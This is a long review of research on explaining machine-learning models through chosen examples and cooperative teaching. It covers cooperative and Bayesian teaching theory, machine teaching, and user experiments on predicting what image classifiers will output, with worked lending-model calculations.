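Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, study the same choice with the roles reversed. A robot has to learn what a person wants from the person's behaviour, without knowing whether the person is trying to teach it. They prove that when both share the same payoff, a wrong assumption about the person does less damage if the robot interprets the behaviour literally. Their experiments with human data also found the assumption of a helpful teacher to be fragile. A robot's designer can choose the literal interpretation, but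 an explanation's designer can't choose how users interpret it, and people in the rectangle game tended to assume they were being helped unless they had feedback to the contrary.

### More examples may not correct the mistake

The trusting user might recover after seeing more cards. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (Wang, Wang and Shafto, 2020) studies a teacher who shows one item at a time. Before each item, the teacher and learner repeat the Sinkhorn iteration with the learner's current beliefs as the prior. The teacher then chooses an item, and the learner updates those beliefs.

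They prove that the learner's belief converges to the truth as the number of items grows. The proof assumes that every item is possible under every concept, so it covers only the version of the lending model that allows occasional exceptions. It also assumes that both parties start from the same matrix, up to a rescaling of its rows and columns, that the teacher knows the learner's initial beliefs, and that the learner hasn't ruled out the truth.

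The paper also derives the long-run speed of learning. There is no general proof that cooperation is faster than ordinary Bayesian learning from random data, but simulations on random matrices strongly suggest that it usually is. For square matrices with more than 17 rows, the cooperative pair learned faster, averaged over the concepts, in all 100 million matrices sampled at each size.

According to another proposition in the paper, a learner who expects cooperation but receives items drawn uniformly at random also becomes certain of one concept in the long run. But the probability that the learner settles on the correct concept is only its initial belief in that concept, no matter how many items arrive.

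In the lending model, suppose the cutoff is 50 and the software keeps drawing at random from the rejected applicants at 20 and 40. The user starts out thinking that cutoffs of 30 and 50 are equally likely. She expects the software to choose helpful examples, allowing for one exception in a hundred. Her belief in a cutoff of 30 rises to 91% if the first card is the applicant at 20, and falls to 9% if it is the applicant at 40. The average is still 50%, and it stays there at every later step because the learner in this model expects the two cards to be equally common overall. Random cards therefore make her more certain without moving her towards the truth on average, and half of all such users end up convinced that the cutoff is 30.

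The model's learner also gives contrary evidence very little weight. If the user is 91% sure the cutoff is 30 and then sees "income 40, rejected", her confidence falls only to 82%. If she took that card at face value, it would fall to 9%.

This happens partly because of the expectation that both cards are equally common. Once the user is 91% sure of a cutoff of 30, this expectation implies that a teacher with that cutoff would show her the applicant at 40 about 45% of the time, although the model rejects such applicants only 1% of the time. A real user would probably become suspicious before this point, but the learner in cooperative inference cannot doubt that the teacher is helping.

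### Small differences in belief

A milder mismatch arises when both parties cooperate but start from slightly different beliefs. The evidence on this in *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* is mostly simulation. In examples with three or four concepts, the learner's eventual success fell roughly in proportion to the gap between the learner's actual prior and the one the teacher assumed. From this the paper conjectures a limit on the loss, but leaves the proof to future work. If the teacher believes that the learner gives the truth a probability of ½, a gap of 0.05 would lower success by at most ten percentage points. When the matrices differed instead, changes of the same size sometimes hardly mattered and sometimes reduced success sharply.

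The paper applies cooperative inference to a small grid with a possible goal in each upper corner. The teacher knows which corner is right and shows it by moving towards it. Moving left and moving up are equally efficient ways to reach the upper left, but moving up would suit the other goal just as well, so the cooperative teacher is more likely to go left. The learner identifies the goal sooner from such moves. However, when the teacher and learner disagreed slightly about how quickly a reward loses value with distance, the cooperative pair was somewhat less stable than ordinary Bayesian learners.

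In the 2019 paper that includes the number words, Wang and colleagues approach the problem through optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that began with Gaspard Monge's problem of moving a pile of earth into a new shape with the least effort. Here, probability is moved instead of earth. A teaching plan distributes the probability of each concept over the available data sets, and a data set has a high cost for a concept if the learner is unlikely to infer the concept from it or if it is hard to show.

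The best plan minimises the average cost minus 1/λ times the plan's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices. The number λ works like the exponent α in the rectangle game. A high value makes the teacher strongly favour the best data, and λ = 1 gives cooperative inference. Sinkhorn iteration finds the plan for any priors, not only uniform ones. Bayesian teaching and machine teaching stop after one step.

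The transport account adds a proof that small differences in the two parties' priors or matrices lead to small differences in their plans, provided the iteration converges for both. In simulations with matrices of up to 400 rows and columns, full mutual reasoning was more robust to such differences than a single step. This doesn't contradict the grid example, where the comparison was with ordinary learners rather than one-step cooperation. The transport account also gives a way to approximately correct a plan once the parties discover a difference, without recalculating it from scratch.

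Differences between the teacher and learner do more harm when greed, λ, is higher. Suppose that each of two cards fits one cutoff only slightly better than the other, by 51 to 49, and that the teacher and learner disagree about which card goes with which cutoff. At λ = 1, the cards carry almost no information, and the index is very close to ½. At λ = 40, the index is 0.28. As λ grows further, it approaches 0 because the teacher ends up always picking the card that the learner misreads.

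In all of these results, both parties follow a cooperative plan and differ only on details, so the results don't cover a user who mistakes a random example for a chosen one.

### Should designers build models that are easier to teach?

Based on their theorem, Yang and colleagues suggest that designers choose models with a high cooperative index, so that a few examples are enough to identify what the model has learned. Bounded noise in the regression example is one such choice. The idea is attractive because designers can address explanation while designing the model, and can compare two designs by calculation before recruiting users.

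The evidence for it is thin, though, because the regression example has only two concepts and two data sets, and Yang and colleagues didn't measure how much the change would reduce accuracy. Bounded noise is also a strong assumption. If one real measurement falls outside the bounds, every curve becomes impossible and the model gives no answer. Someone who adopts the assumption only because it makes the model easier to teach may end up with a model that is easier to explain but worse. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto still listed how to modify models in this way as an open question.

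A high cooperative index also depends on the user. The lending matrix scores 1 only if the user knows the possible cutoffs, knows which cards were available, and expects the lender to have chosen between those cards. If the user wrongly expects the lender to have chosen, the same matrix leads to confident mistakes.

It is safer to use examples that rule out the alternatives by themselves, so that each concept has a small teaching dimension. In the lending model, this only requires that the system be free to show acceptances as well as rejections. The applicant with an income of 40 then identifies the cutoff, which is 30 if the applicant is accepted and 50 if the applicant is rejected. The user reaches the right answer whether or not she thinks someone chose the example for her.

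## Training examples as explanations: the Bayesian teaching proposal

In 2017 Yang and Shafto proposed explaining a model by showing the few training examples that would lead a learner to much the same conclusions as the whole data set. They describe explanation as the inverse of modelling, because training goes from data to a model and explanation goes from the model back to the data that best support it. One well-chosen applicant can explain a lending model that has a single cutoff. An image classifier has no rule that simple, but users can still understand the images it was trained on. A radiologist, for example, can read X-rays without being able to interpret network weights.

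### One step of cooperative inference

The teacher chooses examples by this rule:

P_T(x | Θ) = P_L(Θ | x) P(x) / Σ P_L(Θ | x′) P(x′)

Here x is a set of training examples and Θ is the target inference, which may be the whole model or a part of it, such as one category. P_L(Θ | x) is the probability the learner model assigns to the target given the examples. P(x) is a prior weight on each set, independent of what the set teaches, and designers can use it to favour small sets. The sum in the denominator runs over all candidate sets. The result, P_T(x | Θ), is the probability that the teacher shows x.

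Suppose the teacher can choose between only two sets of pictures. A set of eight would bring the learner's belief in the target to 0.9, and a set of three would bring it to 0.6. If the designer weights the two sets equally, the teacher shows the larger one 60% of the time. If the designer gives the larger set half the weight of the smaller one, because eight pictures are a lot to look at, this falls to 43%.

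The rule is a single step of cooperative inference, so the modelled learner does not consider why the examples were chosen. This means the system can't predict what users will infer from the selection. If three example dogs all happen to be outdoors, the modelled learner may treat the background as irrelevant, while a user who assumes the examples were chosen carefully may conclude that the classifier relies on grass.

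Yang and Shafto say the rule applies to any model that can be expressed as Bayesian inference, which they think covers all areas of machine learning. For a classifier, x is usually a set of labelled examples and Θ the weights that fix the boundary. For a system that learns from rewards, x comes from its history of actions and observations, and Θ includes its policy. But a person has no beliefs about thousands of weights, so a target can be mathematically sound yet useless for explanation. The experiments with people have used targets that someone could plausibly have in mind, such as the typical member of a category.

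### Too many sets to try

If the teacher shows four of 10,000 training images, there are about 4 × 10^14 possible sets. A computer that evaluated a million sets a second would need about 13 years to try them all. Showing five images instead would multiply the number of sets by about 2,000.

Even a single set can be hard to evaluate, because Bayes' rule compares the target with every alternative. In *Toward a general, scaleable framework for Bayesian teaching*, Eaves and Shafto (2016) tackled both problems for topic models, which treat each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. The learner sees the words but doesn't know which topic each came from, so it has to consider every assignment of words to topics. With 16 topics, a 64-word film synopsis has about 10^77 assignments.

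Eaves and Shafto estimate the learner's belief by importance sampling. They draw a manageable number of assignments from a simpler distribution, and weight each draw to correct for how often that distribution produces it. Plausible draws are more useful, so the algorithm assigns one word at a time, guided by the words it has already assigned. In a test with only 59,049 possible assignments, where they could also calculate the exact answer, 1,000 guided draws were equivalent to about 891 ideal ones, and 1,000 unguided draws were equivalent to about 239.

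The proposal uses a second kind of sampling, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, to choose among sets of examples. The algorithm starts with one set, changes a small part of it and compares the scores of the old and new versions. It keeps the new set if it scores higher, and keeps it half the time if it scores half as much. Over a long run, each set turns up as often as the teaching rule requires. The huge sum in the denominator is the same for both sets, so it cancels out of the comparison and doesn't need to be calculated.

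This makes the problem manageable but doesn't fully solve it. Yang and Shafto note in a poster accompanying their proposal that the scores have many separate peaks. A sampler that makes small changes can therefore stay near one good set and miss a better one elsewhere.

Eaves and Shafto first tried the method on simulated learners. Given one to three short documents, learners recovered a three-topic model more accurately from selected documents than from random ones. The advantage largely disappeared with four documents, since a few random documents will usually cover three topics.

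They then applied the method to synopses of 1,000 popular films. The best synopsis for teaching a topic that roughly corresponded to war was that of *Apocalypse Now*. The two synopses with the highest likelihood under that topic were those of *The Celebration* and *Mr. Nobody*, dramas that have nothing to do with war. A synopsis that is probable under the target topic teaches very little if it is just as probable under many other topics. The teaching rule divides a synopsis's likelihood under the target topic by its average probability over all the topics the learner might infer, so it doesn't favor such synopses.

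### What people learned from selected pictures

Good teaching examples can be atypical. In a 2016 experiment, April Schweinhart, Eaves and Shafto compared teaching examples with typical ones, using frames from head-mounted cameras worn by people walking indoors and outdoors. An algorithm sorted the frames into categories by the direction of their lines and edges. Participants then used example pairs to sort ambiguous new pictures. Some saw the pairs that Bayesian teaching rated best, and others saw pairs close to the average of each category. According to Yang and Shafto, people learned the algorithm's categories better from the teaching pairs. The experiment's poster gives a total of 357 participants, which seems inconsistent with its figure of about 60 in each of 12 conditions.

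Vong, Sojitra and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian teaching of image categories*, tested whether the same approach would help people predict a classifier. They trained a form of linear discriminant analysis on 484 photographs of children who looked angry, disgusted, fearful, happy, sad or surprised. This classifier rearranges the images so that the category averages are far apart and images in the same category are close together. The target inference was the classifier's representation of each category's average.

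In this learner model, the best examples need not be average. The learner's initial estimate for each category is the overall average of all the images, and three examples move that estimate only part of the way towards their own average. If categories differ from one another as much as the images within a category do, the estimate moves three quarters of the way. To teach a category whose true average lies 3 units from the overall average, the teacher should therefore exaggerate slightly and pick three images whose average lies 4 units away in the same direction. Only the average of the three images affects the learner's estimate, so the images can differ a good deal from one another.

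Vong and colleagues could rank every set of three examples without sampling, because even the largest category had fewer than 140,000 such sets. They recruited participants online and told them that a robot had learned to sort faces and would give helpful examples. On each of 120 trials, participants saw a new face and three examples from each of two unnamed categories, then guessed which category the robot would choose. They received no feedback. Of the 105 participants, 36 saw the sets that the teaching rule ranked highest, 36 saw random sets and 33 saw the lowest-ranked sets.

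| Examples shown | Guesses that matched the classifier |
|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 72.5% |
| Random | 69.3% |
| Lowest-ranked | 66.6% |

The order matches the theory's prediction, and the trend was statistically significant (p = 0.013), but the effect is small, as Vong and colleagues acknowledge. Over the 88 trials they analysed, the best examples produced about three more correct guesses per person than random ones, and about five more than the worst.

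Part of the reason may be that people already know what angry and happy faces look like. The classifier agreed with the true emotion in 78 of the 88 trials, so someone who ignored the examples and recognised every emotion correctly would have scored 89%, well above any of the groups. The experiment therefore couldn't clearly separate learning about the classifier from belief projection. Yang and colleagues focused on that distinction in later work with a photograph classifier.

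The selection rule was also flawed because it ranked examples for each category separately, without considering the face that participants had to judge or the other category on the screen. As a result, some of the supposedly unhelpful sets worked well for both the simulated learner and the participants. The simulated learner's confidence in the classifier's answer correlated with the participants' performance at 0.49. It therefore accounted for only about a quarter of the variation, though that is quite good for a model that represents each face as 75 numbers derived from grey pixels.

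Everyone in the experiment expected helpful examples, including the people who saw the worst ones. The results therefore can't show whether participants reasoned about why the robot chose the pictures, as cooperative inference predicts, or considered only the pictures themselves.

### Four methods in four parts

The 2017 proposal concerned examples, but the same rule works when x is another kind of explanation. In 2021 Yang, Folke and Shafto used the rule to divide any explanation method into the target inference, the explanation, the learner model and the teacher model. The teacher model, which is the procedure that picks the explanation, follows from the other parts once the designer has decided which explanations are available and which to prefer. For example, a designer might restrict saliency maps for chest X-rays to the lungs.

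The table shows how they analyse four well-known methods. MMD-critic explains a category with prototypes, which are representative images, and criticisms, which are images the prototypes represent badly. RISE and SHAP score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. LIME is the mimic-learning method from the first section.

| Method | Target inference | Explanation | Learner model | How the teacher chooses |
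|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD-critic | The range of images in a category, as the model represents it | A few training images | Compares the range suggested by the chosen images with the real one | Closest match for prototypes, largest mismatch for criticisms |
| RISE | The label that the model gave one image | A mask that leaves the important pixels visible | The classifier itself, applied to the masked image | Averages over masks, weighted by how well they preserve the label |
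| SHAP | The model's prediction for one case | A score for each feature | Adds up the scores | Only one set of scores meets the method's conditions |
| LIME | The decision boundary near one case | The weights of a linear model | Measures how well the linear boundary matches the real one | Picks the best match |

Writing the methods this way shows that they make some surprising assumptions about their readers. RISE uses the classifier as its own learner model. If a patch of snow is enough for the classifier to output "husky", the patch counts as a good explanation of that label under the rule, even though a person who saw only the snow wouldn't think of a dog. The person might still learn that the classifier relies on snow, which is useful, but the learner model doesn't include that inference.

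LIME has a different gap, because its learner model receives the weights of a linear model, while the user of an image classifier usually sees only the regions with positive weights. Yang, Folke and Shafto remark that choosing which features to show the user is another teaching problem.

Criticisms fit the framework least well. In the table's terms, they are the images that would move the learner furthest from the target. They help only because the user knows they are exceptions. That tells the user something about why the system chose them, which is knowledge that one-step teaching leaves out.

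### Evidence for a particular user

On this view, an explanation should contain evidence that changes a particular user's belief about a stated target, in a form simple enough for that user to understand. This requires more than a true description of the model. If a loan officer already expects the model to reject an applicant, even an accurate list of reasons for the rejection can't improve her prediction. Yang, Folke and Shafto conclude that testing explanations makes sense only where users' beliefs about a model start out wrong.

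How much detail to include depends on the target and the user. A complicated boundary may need many examples, and a specialist can usually handle more of them than a novice because she has learned to group the relevant details. Format also matters, since people interpret probabilities more accurately as natural frequencies, such as "10 out of 1,000 applicants", than as conditional probabilities. Lage and colleagues varied the complexity of explanations and measured how quickly and accurately people used them. Yang, Folke and Shafto criticise this experiment for ignoring what the extra complexity might add.

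The learner model has to describe real users reasonably well, or the teacher will optimise the wrong thing. Ma, Nowak and colleagues (2018), in *Teacher Improves Learning by Selecting a Training Subset*, show how much a teacher can gain from knowing the learner exactly. One of their learners places a cutoff halfway between the closest pair of examples with opposite labels. They prove that this learner can do better with one selected pair than with the entire training set. Making the training set ten times larger reduces the error from using all of it to roughly a tenth, and the error from using the best pair to roughly a hundredth.

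This result depends heavily on the learner. Suppose the lending model's cutoff is an income of 50,000, and the closest cases in the training data are a rejected applicant with an income of 48,000 and an accepted one with 58,000. A learner who takes the midpoint would put the cutoff at 53,000. The teacher can correct this by showing only two other cases, a rejected applicant with 40,000 and an accepted one with 60,000, whose midpoint is 50,000. But another learner might assume that the lowest accepted income is the cutoff. This learner would infer a cutoff of 58,000 from all the data and 60,000 from the selected pair, so the teacher's choice makes the error worse.

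Yang, Folke and Shafto recommend separate learner models for different groups, such as engineers and clinicians. They also suggest building known biases into these models, such as people's tendency to learn more from information that supports what they already believe, which a standard Bayesian learner lacks. To check a learner model, they would show users both explanations the model predicts will work and ones it predicts will fail. Vong and colleagues' use of the lowest-ranked examples is a check of this kind.

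In *I-CEE*, Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023) apply a similar idea to image classifiers by tailoring explanations to the user's expertise. They object that most methods give every user the same explanation.

### Do people add up the scores?

SHAP's learner model adds up the scores of all the features. Only some of the students in Rawshan and colleagues' wine experiment did roughly that, so the additive model describes some readers fairly well and others poorly.

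A reader who adds perfectly may still learn little about the model's next decision. Suppose a lending model rejects only applicants who have both low income and high debt. Half of applicants have low income, half have high debt, and the two are unrelated, so the model rejects a quarter of applicants. Now it rejects someone who has both.

SHAP scores a feature by how much revealing it changes the expected prediction, averaged over the possible orders of revealing the features. If the low income is revealed first, the chance of rejection rises from 25% to 50%. If it is revealed after the high debt, the chance rises from 50% to 100%. The average rise is 37.5 percentage points, and the high debt gets the same score. Adding both scores to the initial 25% gives 100%, which is the model's prediction.

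The next applicant has a low income but also a low debt, and the model accepts every such applicant. A reader who keeps the income score and drops the debt score gets 62.5% and might reasonably expect another rejection. A reader who guesses that a low debt counts by the same amount in the other direction gets 25%, which is closer but still wrong. The original explanation didn't show that the two features matter only in combination.

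The problem comes from what SHAP's scores are meant to reproduce, which is the prediction for one case. The user can usually see that prediction already. To use the scores as a guide to other applicants, the user has to make a further inference, which the learner model doesn't describe. Two examples of accepted applicants would work better here, one with low income and low debt and one with high income and high debt. Together with the rejection, they show that neither low income nor high debt is enough on its own for the model to reject someone.

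According to Yang, Folke and Shafto, the original SHAP paper tested the method by asking people to assign weights to features and comparing those weights with the method's scores. Agreement would show that the scores match how people divide up responsibility for an outcome, but not that people who read the scores can predict what the model does next.

### Can developers combine parts that have passed?

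Yang, Folke and Shafto hope that developers will test the parts of an explanation method separately, as programmers test individual functions, and then combine the parts that pass. A developer might require, for instance, that users catch the model's mistakes 95% of the time. Every test has to be a user study because an explanation is supposed to change what people believe.

Evaluating parts instead of whole combinations could greatly reduce the testing needed. For example, five targets, five kinds of explanation and five learner models give 125 combinations but only 15 parts. According to the abstract of the 2021 paper, new combinations won't need individual evaluation if their parts have passed, but the discussion leaves the validity of recombined methods to future research.

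Some combinations are impossible for technical reasons. A target inside the model, such as the category averages in the face experiment, works only with a learner model of the same mathematical form. But any kind of explanation can in principle convey a target that concerns the model's behaviour, such as its boundary near one case. For example, a developer could fit a small decision tree to LIME's target instead of a line.

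The bigger obstacle is that a learner model describes how a person infers a particular target from a particular explanation, so changing either one creates a new inference that nobody has tested. If one study finds that people can learn a boundary from pairs of examples, and another finds that people read feature weights quickly and correctly, neither study shows that people can work out the boundary from the weights.

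Yang, Folke and Shafto suggest a partial check. Researchers could take three predicted labels, show users sets of two, three or four images for each, and see whether the same label is always the hardest to predict. If it is, the difficulty of the target doesn't depend on the size of the set. If the order of difficulty changes, developers should treat target and explanation as a unit. The check is sensible, and it becomes more reassuring as it covers more kinds of explanation. However, results for two, three and four images provide very little evidence about what will happen when a decision tree replaces the images.

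Separate tests are therefore most useful for rejecting parts early. A format that users can't read will fail in every combination, so one study can rule out many designs. The developer still has to test the chosen combination, but doesn't have to test all 125.

### Examples that are simple as well as few

A project in Norway and Spain starts from machine teaching, which searches for the smallest sufficient set of examples. The human user is the learner, and the target is all or part of an opaque model. The Research Council of Norway funds the project, and the partners are the University of Bergen, the Valencian research institute VRAIN, the oil and gas company Equinor and the hydroelectric producer BKK, now called Eviny. The two lines of research have been in contact. According to the University of Bergen, Shafto gave a talk, "XAI as Cooperative Communication", at the project's workshop in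 Madeira in January 2023.

The project's main addition is a measure of how simple each example is. If examples are only counted, a plain picture and a cluttered one are treated as equally easy, but a user might learn faster from four plain pictures than from two cluttered ones. The researchers want measures of simplicity that agree with what people find simple, and a teacher that accounts for both simplicity and number.

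The work began with an artificial task. The thesis *Machine Teaching for Explainable AI* presents a proof of concept in which a neural network classifies small images of letters by a logical rule, such as "contains an A but not a B". The system describes each image in a simple language of letters, which lets it estimate how complicated an example will seem to a person and how a person might reason from it. Such a rule is more practical than an ordinary image category because a participant can state it in a few words and the experimenter can check whether it is right.

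The group then ran several studies with people on tasks of this kind, in which the letters could also vary in size and rotation. Participants identified the rule more successfully from the system's examples than from random ones. The researchers also studied the effect of telling people which features mattered. This is relevant to the learner model because someone who doesn't know that rotation is irrelevant has many more possible rules to rule out. Logical rules about letters are much tidier than anything an industrial model learns, so these results support the method more than its use at an energy company.

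A person can also express the same rule in different ways. "Reject incomes below 50" and "accept incomes of 50 or more and reject the rest" describe the same lending model. *When Redundancy Matters* (Ferri, Garigliotti and colleagues, 2024) studies machine teaching where concepts have many equivalent representations. ML Anthology lists a version published in the *Machine Learning Journal* in 2026. For explanation, how a rule is expressed matters mainly when a researcher asks users to state what they learned. Both versions of the lending rule get the same score on a test of fidelity because they produce the same predictions.

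More recent work has moved to data closer to what the industrial partners might use. The University of Bergen's *Papers*, a list of the project's publications, includes an interactive tool from 2024 for examining time-series classifiers, which label data such as sensor readings, and an evaluation of whether inspecting such models benefits end users. Explanation by examples is hard with time series because a long jagged curve means little to most people, even with a label, whereas they can see what is in a photograph.

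Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification*, address this by simplifying the curves before anyone sees them. They compare a simplified curve's complexity with its loyalty, meaning whether the classifier gives it the same label as the original. A straight line is easy to read but may get a different label, while a curve that keeps every small movement keeps its label but is no easier to read than the original. This is the trade-off between complexity and information that Yang, Folke and Shafto describe, in a form a computer can measure. Loyalty depends only on the classifier's response, so a user study is still needed to test whether people who see the simplified curves can predict the classifier's next answer.

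## Predicting an image classifier: an experiment with 631 participants

In 2021, Yang and colleagues showed people a photograph and two labels, and asked which label an image classifier had given the photograph. The classifier was a version of ResNet-50, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories such as dog breeds and household objects. Participants knew it only as a robot that had learned to classify images and sometimes made mistakes. Each participant made 150 predictions in about 15 minutes, without feedback. Yang and colleagues recruited 656 people online and excluded 25 who answered too fast, which left 631.

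One photograph shows a barn with a weathervane, and the two labels are "barn" and "flagpole". The classifier labeled it "flagpole", so a participant who picks "barn" has predicted the classifier's answer incorrectly.

The experiment varied category names, examples and saliency maps. Some participants saw the categories' real names, while others saw "Category A" and "Category B". Some saw two example photographs from each category, which were either helpful or "random", and others saw no examples. Some saw a saliency map for every photograph on the screen, either as a colour overlay or as a version with the unimportant parts blurred, and others saw no maps. Of the 18 combinations, Yang and colleagues dropped the three with neither real names nor examples, because participants could only have guessed, leaving 15 conditions. The two kinds of map had similar effects, and the main analyses combine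 them.

### How the learner model scored four photographs

The teacher chose examples by Bayesian teaching, so it needed a learner model that could score any set of four photographs. Yang and colleagues used the network itself to turn each photograph into a list of numbers. A simple statistical model then estimated each category's centre from its two examples and calculated how well the new photograph fitted each category. The score is

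score = f(photo | predicted pair) / [f(photo | predicted pair) + f(photo | other pair)]

The predicted pair is the two examples from the category the classifier chose, and f measures how probable the new photograph is as another member of the same category. The examples would lead the learner model to the classifier's answer if the score is near 1, and to the other label if it is near 0.

Suppose that one number is enough to describe a photograph, that the overall average is 0, and that categories differ from one another as much as photographs within a category do. With two examples of a category, the learner model places the category's centre two thirds of the way from 0 to the examples' average. Two flagpoles at 3 put the flagpole centre at 2, and barns at −3 and 0 put the barn centre at −1. A new photograph at 1 is closer to the flagpole centre, and the score for "flagpole" is 0.75. If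 the teacher replaces the barn at 0 with a less ambiguous one at −3, the barn centre moves to −2 and the score for "flagpole" rises to 0.95.

Each pair of categories allows about 10^11 sets of examples, so Yang and colleagues searched about a million per trial. Helpful sets had to score above 0.8. Yang and colleagues chose the "random" sets so that their scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, which means that about half favoured the wrong answer. This may have made them a weaker baseline than four photographs drawn at random from the training data.

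The learner model and the classifier share a network and statistical settings. They differ only in how many examples they use, four for the learner model and roughly 100,000 for the classifier. Sharing the network and settings makes the scores easy to calculate, but it assumes that people compare photographs in much the same way as the network does.

### Why two thirds of the trials were errors

The classifier was right in 50 of the 150 trials and wrong in 100. To cover a wide range of its behaviour, Yang and colleagues drew categories from those that were easiest for it to classify, those that were hardest and those it most often confused with either.

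A large share of errors also helps to separate understanding from belief projection. Telling them apart was difficult in the face experiment because its classifier was usually right. Here, someone who names what is in each photograph gets a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 0% and a fidelity of 33%. Guessing at random gives 50% on all three.

The main comparison is between 76 people who saw only the photograph and the category names, and 66 who also saw helpful examples and saliency maps.

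| | No explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, all trials | 49.83% | 55.04% |
| Sensitivity, classifier right | 85.26% | 78.90% |
| Specificity, classifier wrong | 32.54% | 43.98% |

All three differences are statistically significant. Without an explanation, people mostly predicted the true label, whether or not the classifier had given it. The explanations made them better at predicting errors and slightly worse at predicting correct answers. Even so, 55% is not much better than a coin toss, and people with the full explanation still failed to predict more than half of the errors. Results also varied more within this group, so some people probably gained much more than others.

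### Do people project, or do they just trust the classifier?

Besides a gap between sensitivity and specificity, belief projection predicts that people will be most confident that the classifier is right when they find the photograph easy, because they expect it to agree with them. Most people can tell a barn from a flagpole, but fewer can tell a Border terrier from a Norwich terrier. Seven raters independently marked each pair of categories as familiar if they thought they could match the names to the pictures.

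The results fit the prediction. When the classifier was right, the odds that participants predicted its answer were about three times as high for a pair that all seven raters found familiar as for one that none did. When it was wrong, familiarity made participants worse at predicting its answer, and the odds were about 0.4 times as high.

If participants overestimated the robot's accuracy, that would explain these results equally well. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people tend to overestimate how well AI agents perform compared with themselves, and that they expect an agent that is good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. A participant who thinks the robot is nearly always right will also pick the true label, and will know the true label more often when the categories are familiar.

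Someone who overestimates the classifier mainly needs to know its error rate, while someone who projects her own judgements onto it needs to learn how its labels differ from hers. Yang and colleagues could have helped to separate the two explanations by telling another group of participants that the robot was wrong in two thirds of the trials. Anyone in that group who could recognise the objects could have reached 67% fidelity by always choosing the false label. That is higher than the fidelity the full explanation produced, and it requires no understanding of the classifier beyond its error rate.

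Tasks without a correct answer provide cleaner evidence of projection. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what the language model GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf in a series of decision problems. Their average predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Where the choice is a matter of preference, confidence in the model's accuracy can't easily explain this result. However, GPT-4o writes like a person, and people may project less onto an image classifier.

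### Maps and examples had different effects

The full explanation combined saliency maps with examples, but the other conditions let Yang and colleagues estimate the effect of each separately. Across all participants, maps multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about 1.5 when the classifier was wrong and by about 0.57 when it was right. Applying these multipliers to the group without explanations raises specificity to about 43% and lowers sensitivity to about 77%. These changes are nearly as large as the differences in the main comparison, so the maps probably account for most of that result.

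Showing participants examples did not significantly affect how well they predicted the classifier, whether it was right or wrong. But when the classifier was right, the odds of a correct prediction were about twice as high with helpful examples as with "random" ones. When it was wrong, the difference was tiny and not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

The learner model's scores show the same pattern. Higher scores were associated with better predictions when the classifier was right, but had no relation to people's predictions when it was wrong (p = 0.89). Yang and colleagues conclude that the model can identify both good and bad explanations. Their data support this only for the classifier's correct answers, which people without explanations already predicted 85% of the time.

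The effects also depended on how familiar the categories were. Examples helped most when the categories were unfamiliar and the classifier was right, presumably because two photographs of each breed show a novice what to look for. Maps weakened the link between familiarity and prediction whether the classifier was right or wrong, so people with maps relied less on whether they found the photograph easy. Yang and colleagues suggest that a map can reveal the classifier's attention to a part that makes no sense, such as the weathervane instead of the barn, or to an ambiguous part, such as thin metal strips that could belong to an electric fan or a buckle. People can notice this only if they know what barns and buckles look like. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto later modeled how people interpret such maps.

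Yang and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise helpful examples. They showed 74 other participants a photograph, its label and two pairs of examples, and asked which pair had influenced the classifier more. Participants chose the helpful pair over a randomly drawn one 53% of the time, barely above chance, and over a deliberately misleading one 64% of the time. They could therefore reject misleading examples more easily than they could tell helpful examples from random ones. The preference for helpful pairs was stronger for unfamiliar categories.

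### Better judgement or more doubt?

An explanation could raise specificity simply by making people suspicious of every answer. Suppose people without explanations had randomly switched some of their answers from the true label to the false one, enough to lower their sensitivity to 78.90%. Their specificity would have risen from 32.54% to about 38%. With explanations, it was 43.98%, so by this rough estimate indiscriminate doubt could account for a little under half of the gain.

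But people probably don't doubt at random. They are more likely to change their minds about photographs that already look ambiguous, and the classifier may get those wrong more often. Signal detection theory allows for this. It is a standard way to separate how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they give a particular answer. Under its usual assumptions, added caution alone would raise specificity to about 42%. By that estimate, the explanations made people more sceptical but hardly any better at telling errors from correct answers. The calculation is only approximate because it uses averages over many people and photographs. Analysing the raw data person by person could give a better estimate.

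An earlier experiment, reported in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020), supports this sceptical reading. Shen and Huang showed online workers photographs that a classifier had mislabelled. They told the workers the correct label and that the classifier had made a mistake, then asked which of five labels it had given instead. Half the predictions came with saliency maps, which should help with this task if they show what a classifier responded to.

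Instead, the maps made people's predictions less accurate. In the first experiment, accuracy was 81% without maps and 73% with them. In the second, which showed the same photographs to separate groups of workers, it was 73% without maps and 63% with them. The loss was largest when the classifier had confused two things that look alike or had made an error because of the background. For example, it labelled one photograph "shower curtain" because it showed a bathroom, although there was no curtain in it.

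The two studies are compatible if maps mainly raise doubt. Yang and colleagues' participants didn't know which answers were errors, so doubt improved their predictions in the error trials. Shen and Huang's workers already knew that every answer was an error, so further doubt couldn't help them. They could often find the wrong label by asking what else the photograph resembled, and a map that hid most of the picture may have made this harder. The studies differ in other ways. Shen and Huang displayed five maps at once, made by three methods. They also drew the other four options at random from the remaining labels, so many were easy to rule out.

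### When errors are less common

Because errors made up two thirds of the trials, overall fidelity rewarded suspicion far more than it would with most classifiers in use. If e is the share of cases that the classifier gets wrong, then

fidelity = (1 − e) × sensitivity + e × specificity

The table applies this formula to the sensitivity and specificity that Yang and colleagues reported. Its figures are calculated from those rates and were not measured in the experiment.

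| Share of errors | Fidelity without explanation | Fidelity with explanation | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80.0% | 75.4% | −4.6 |
| 25% | 72.1% | 70.2% | −1.9 |
| 36% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 0 |
| 50% | 58.9% | 61.4% | +2.5 |
| 67% | 50.1% | 55.6% | +5.5 |

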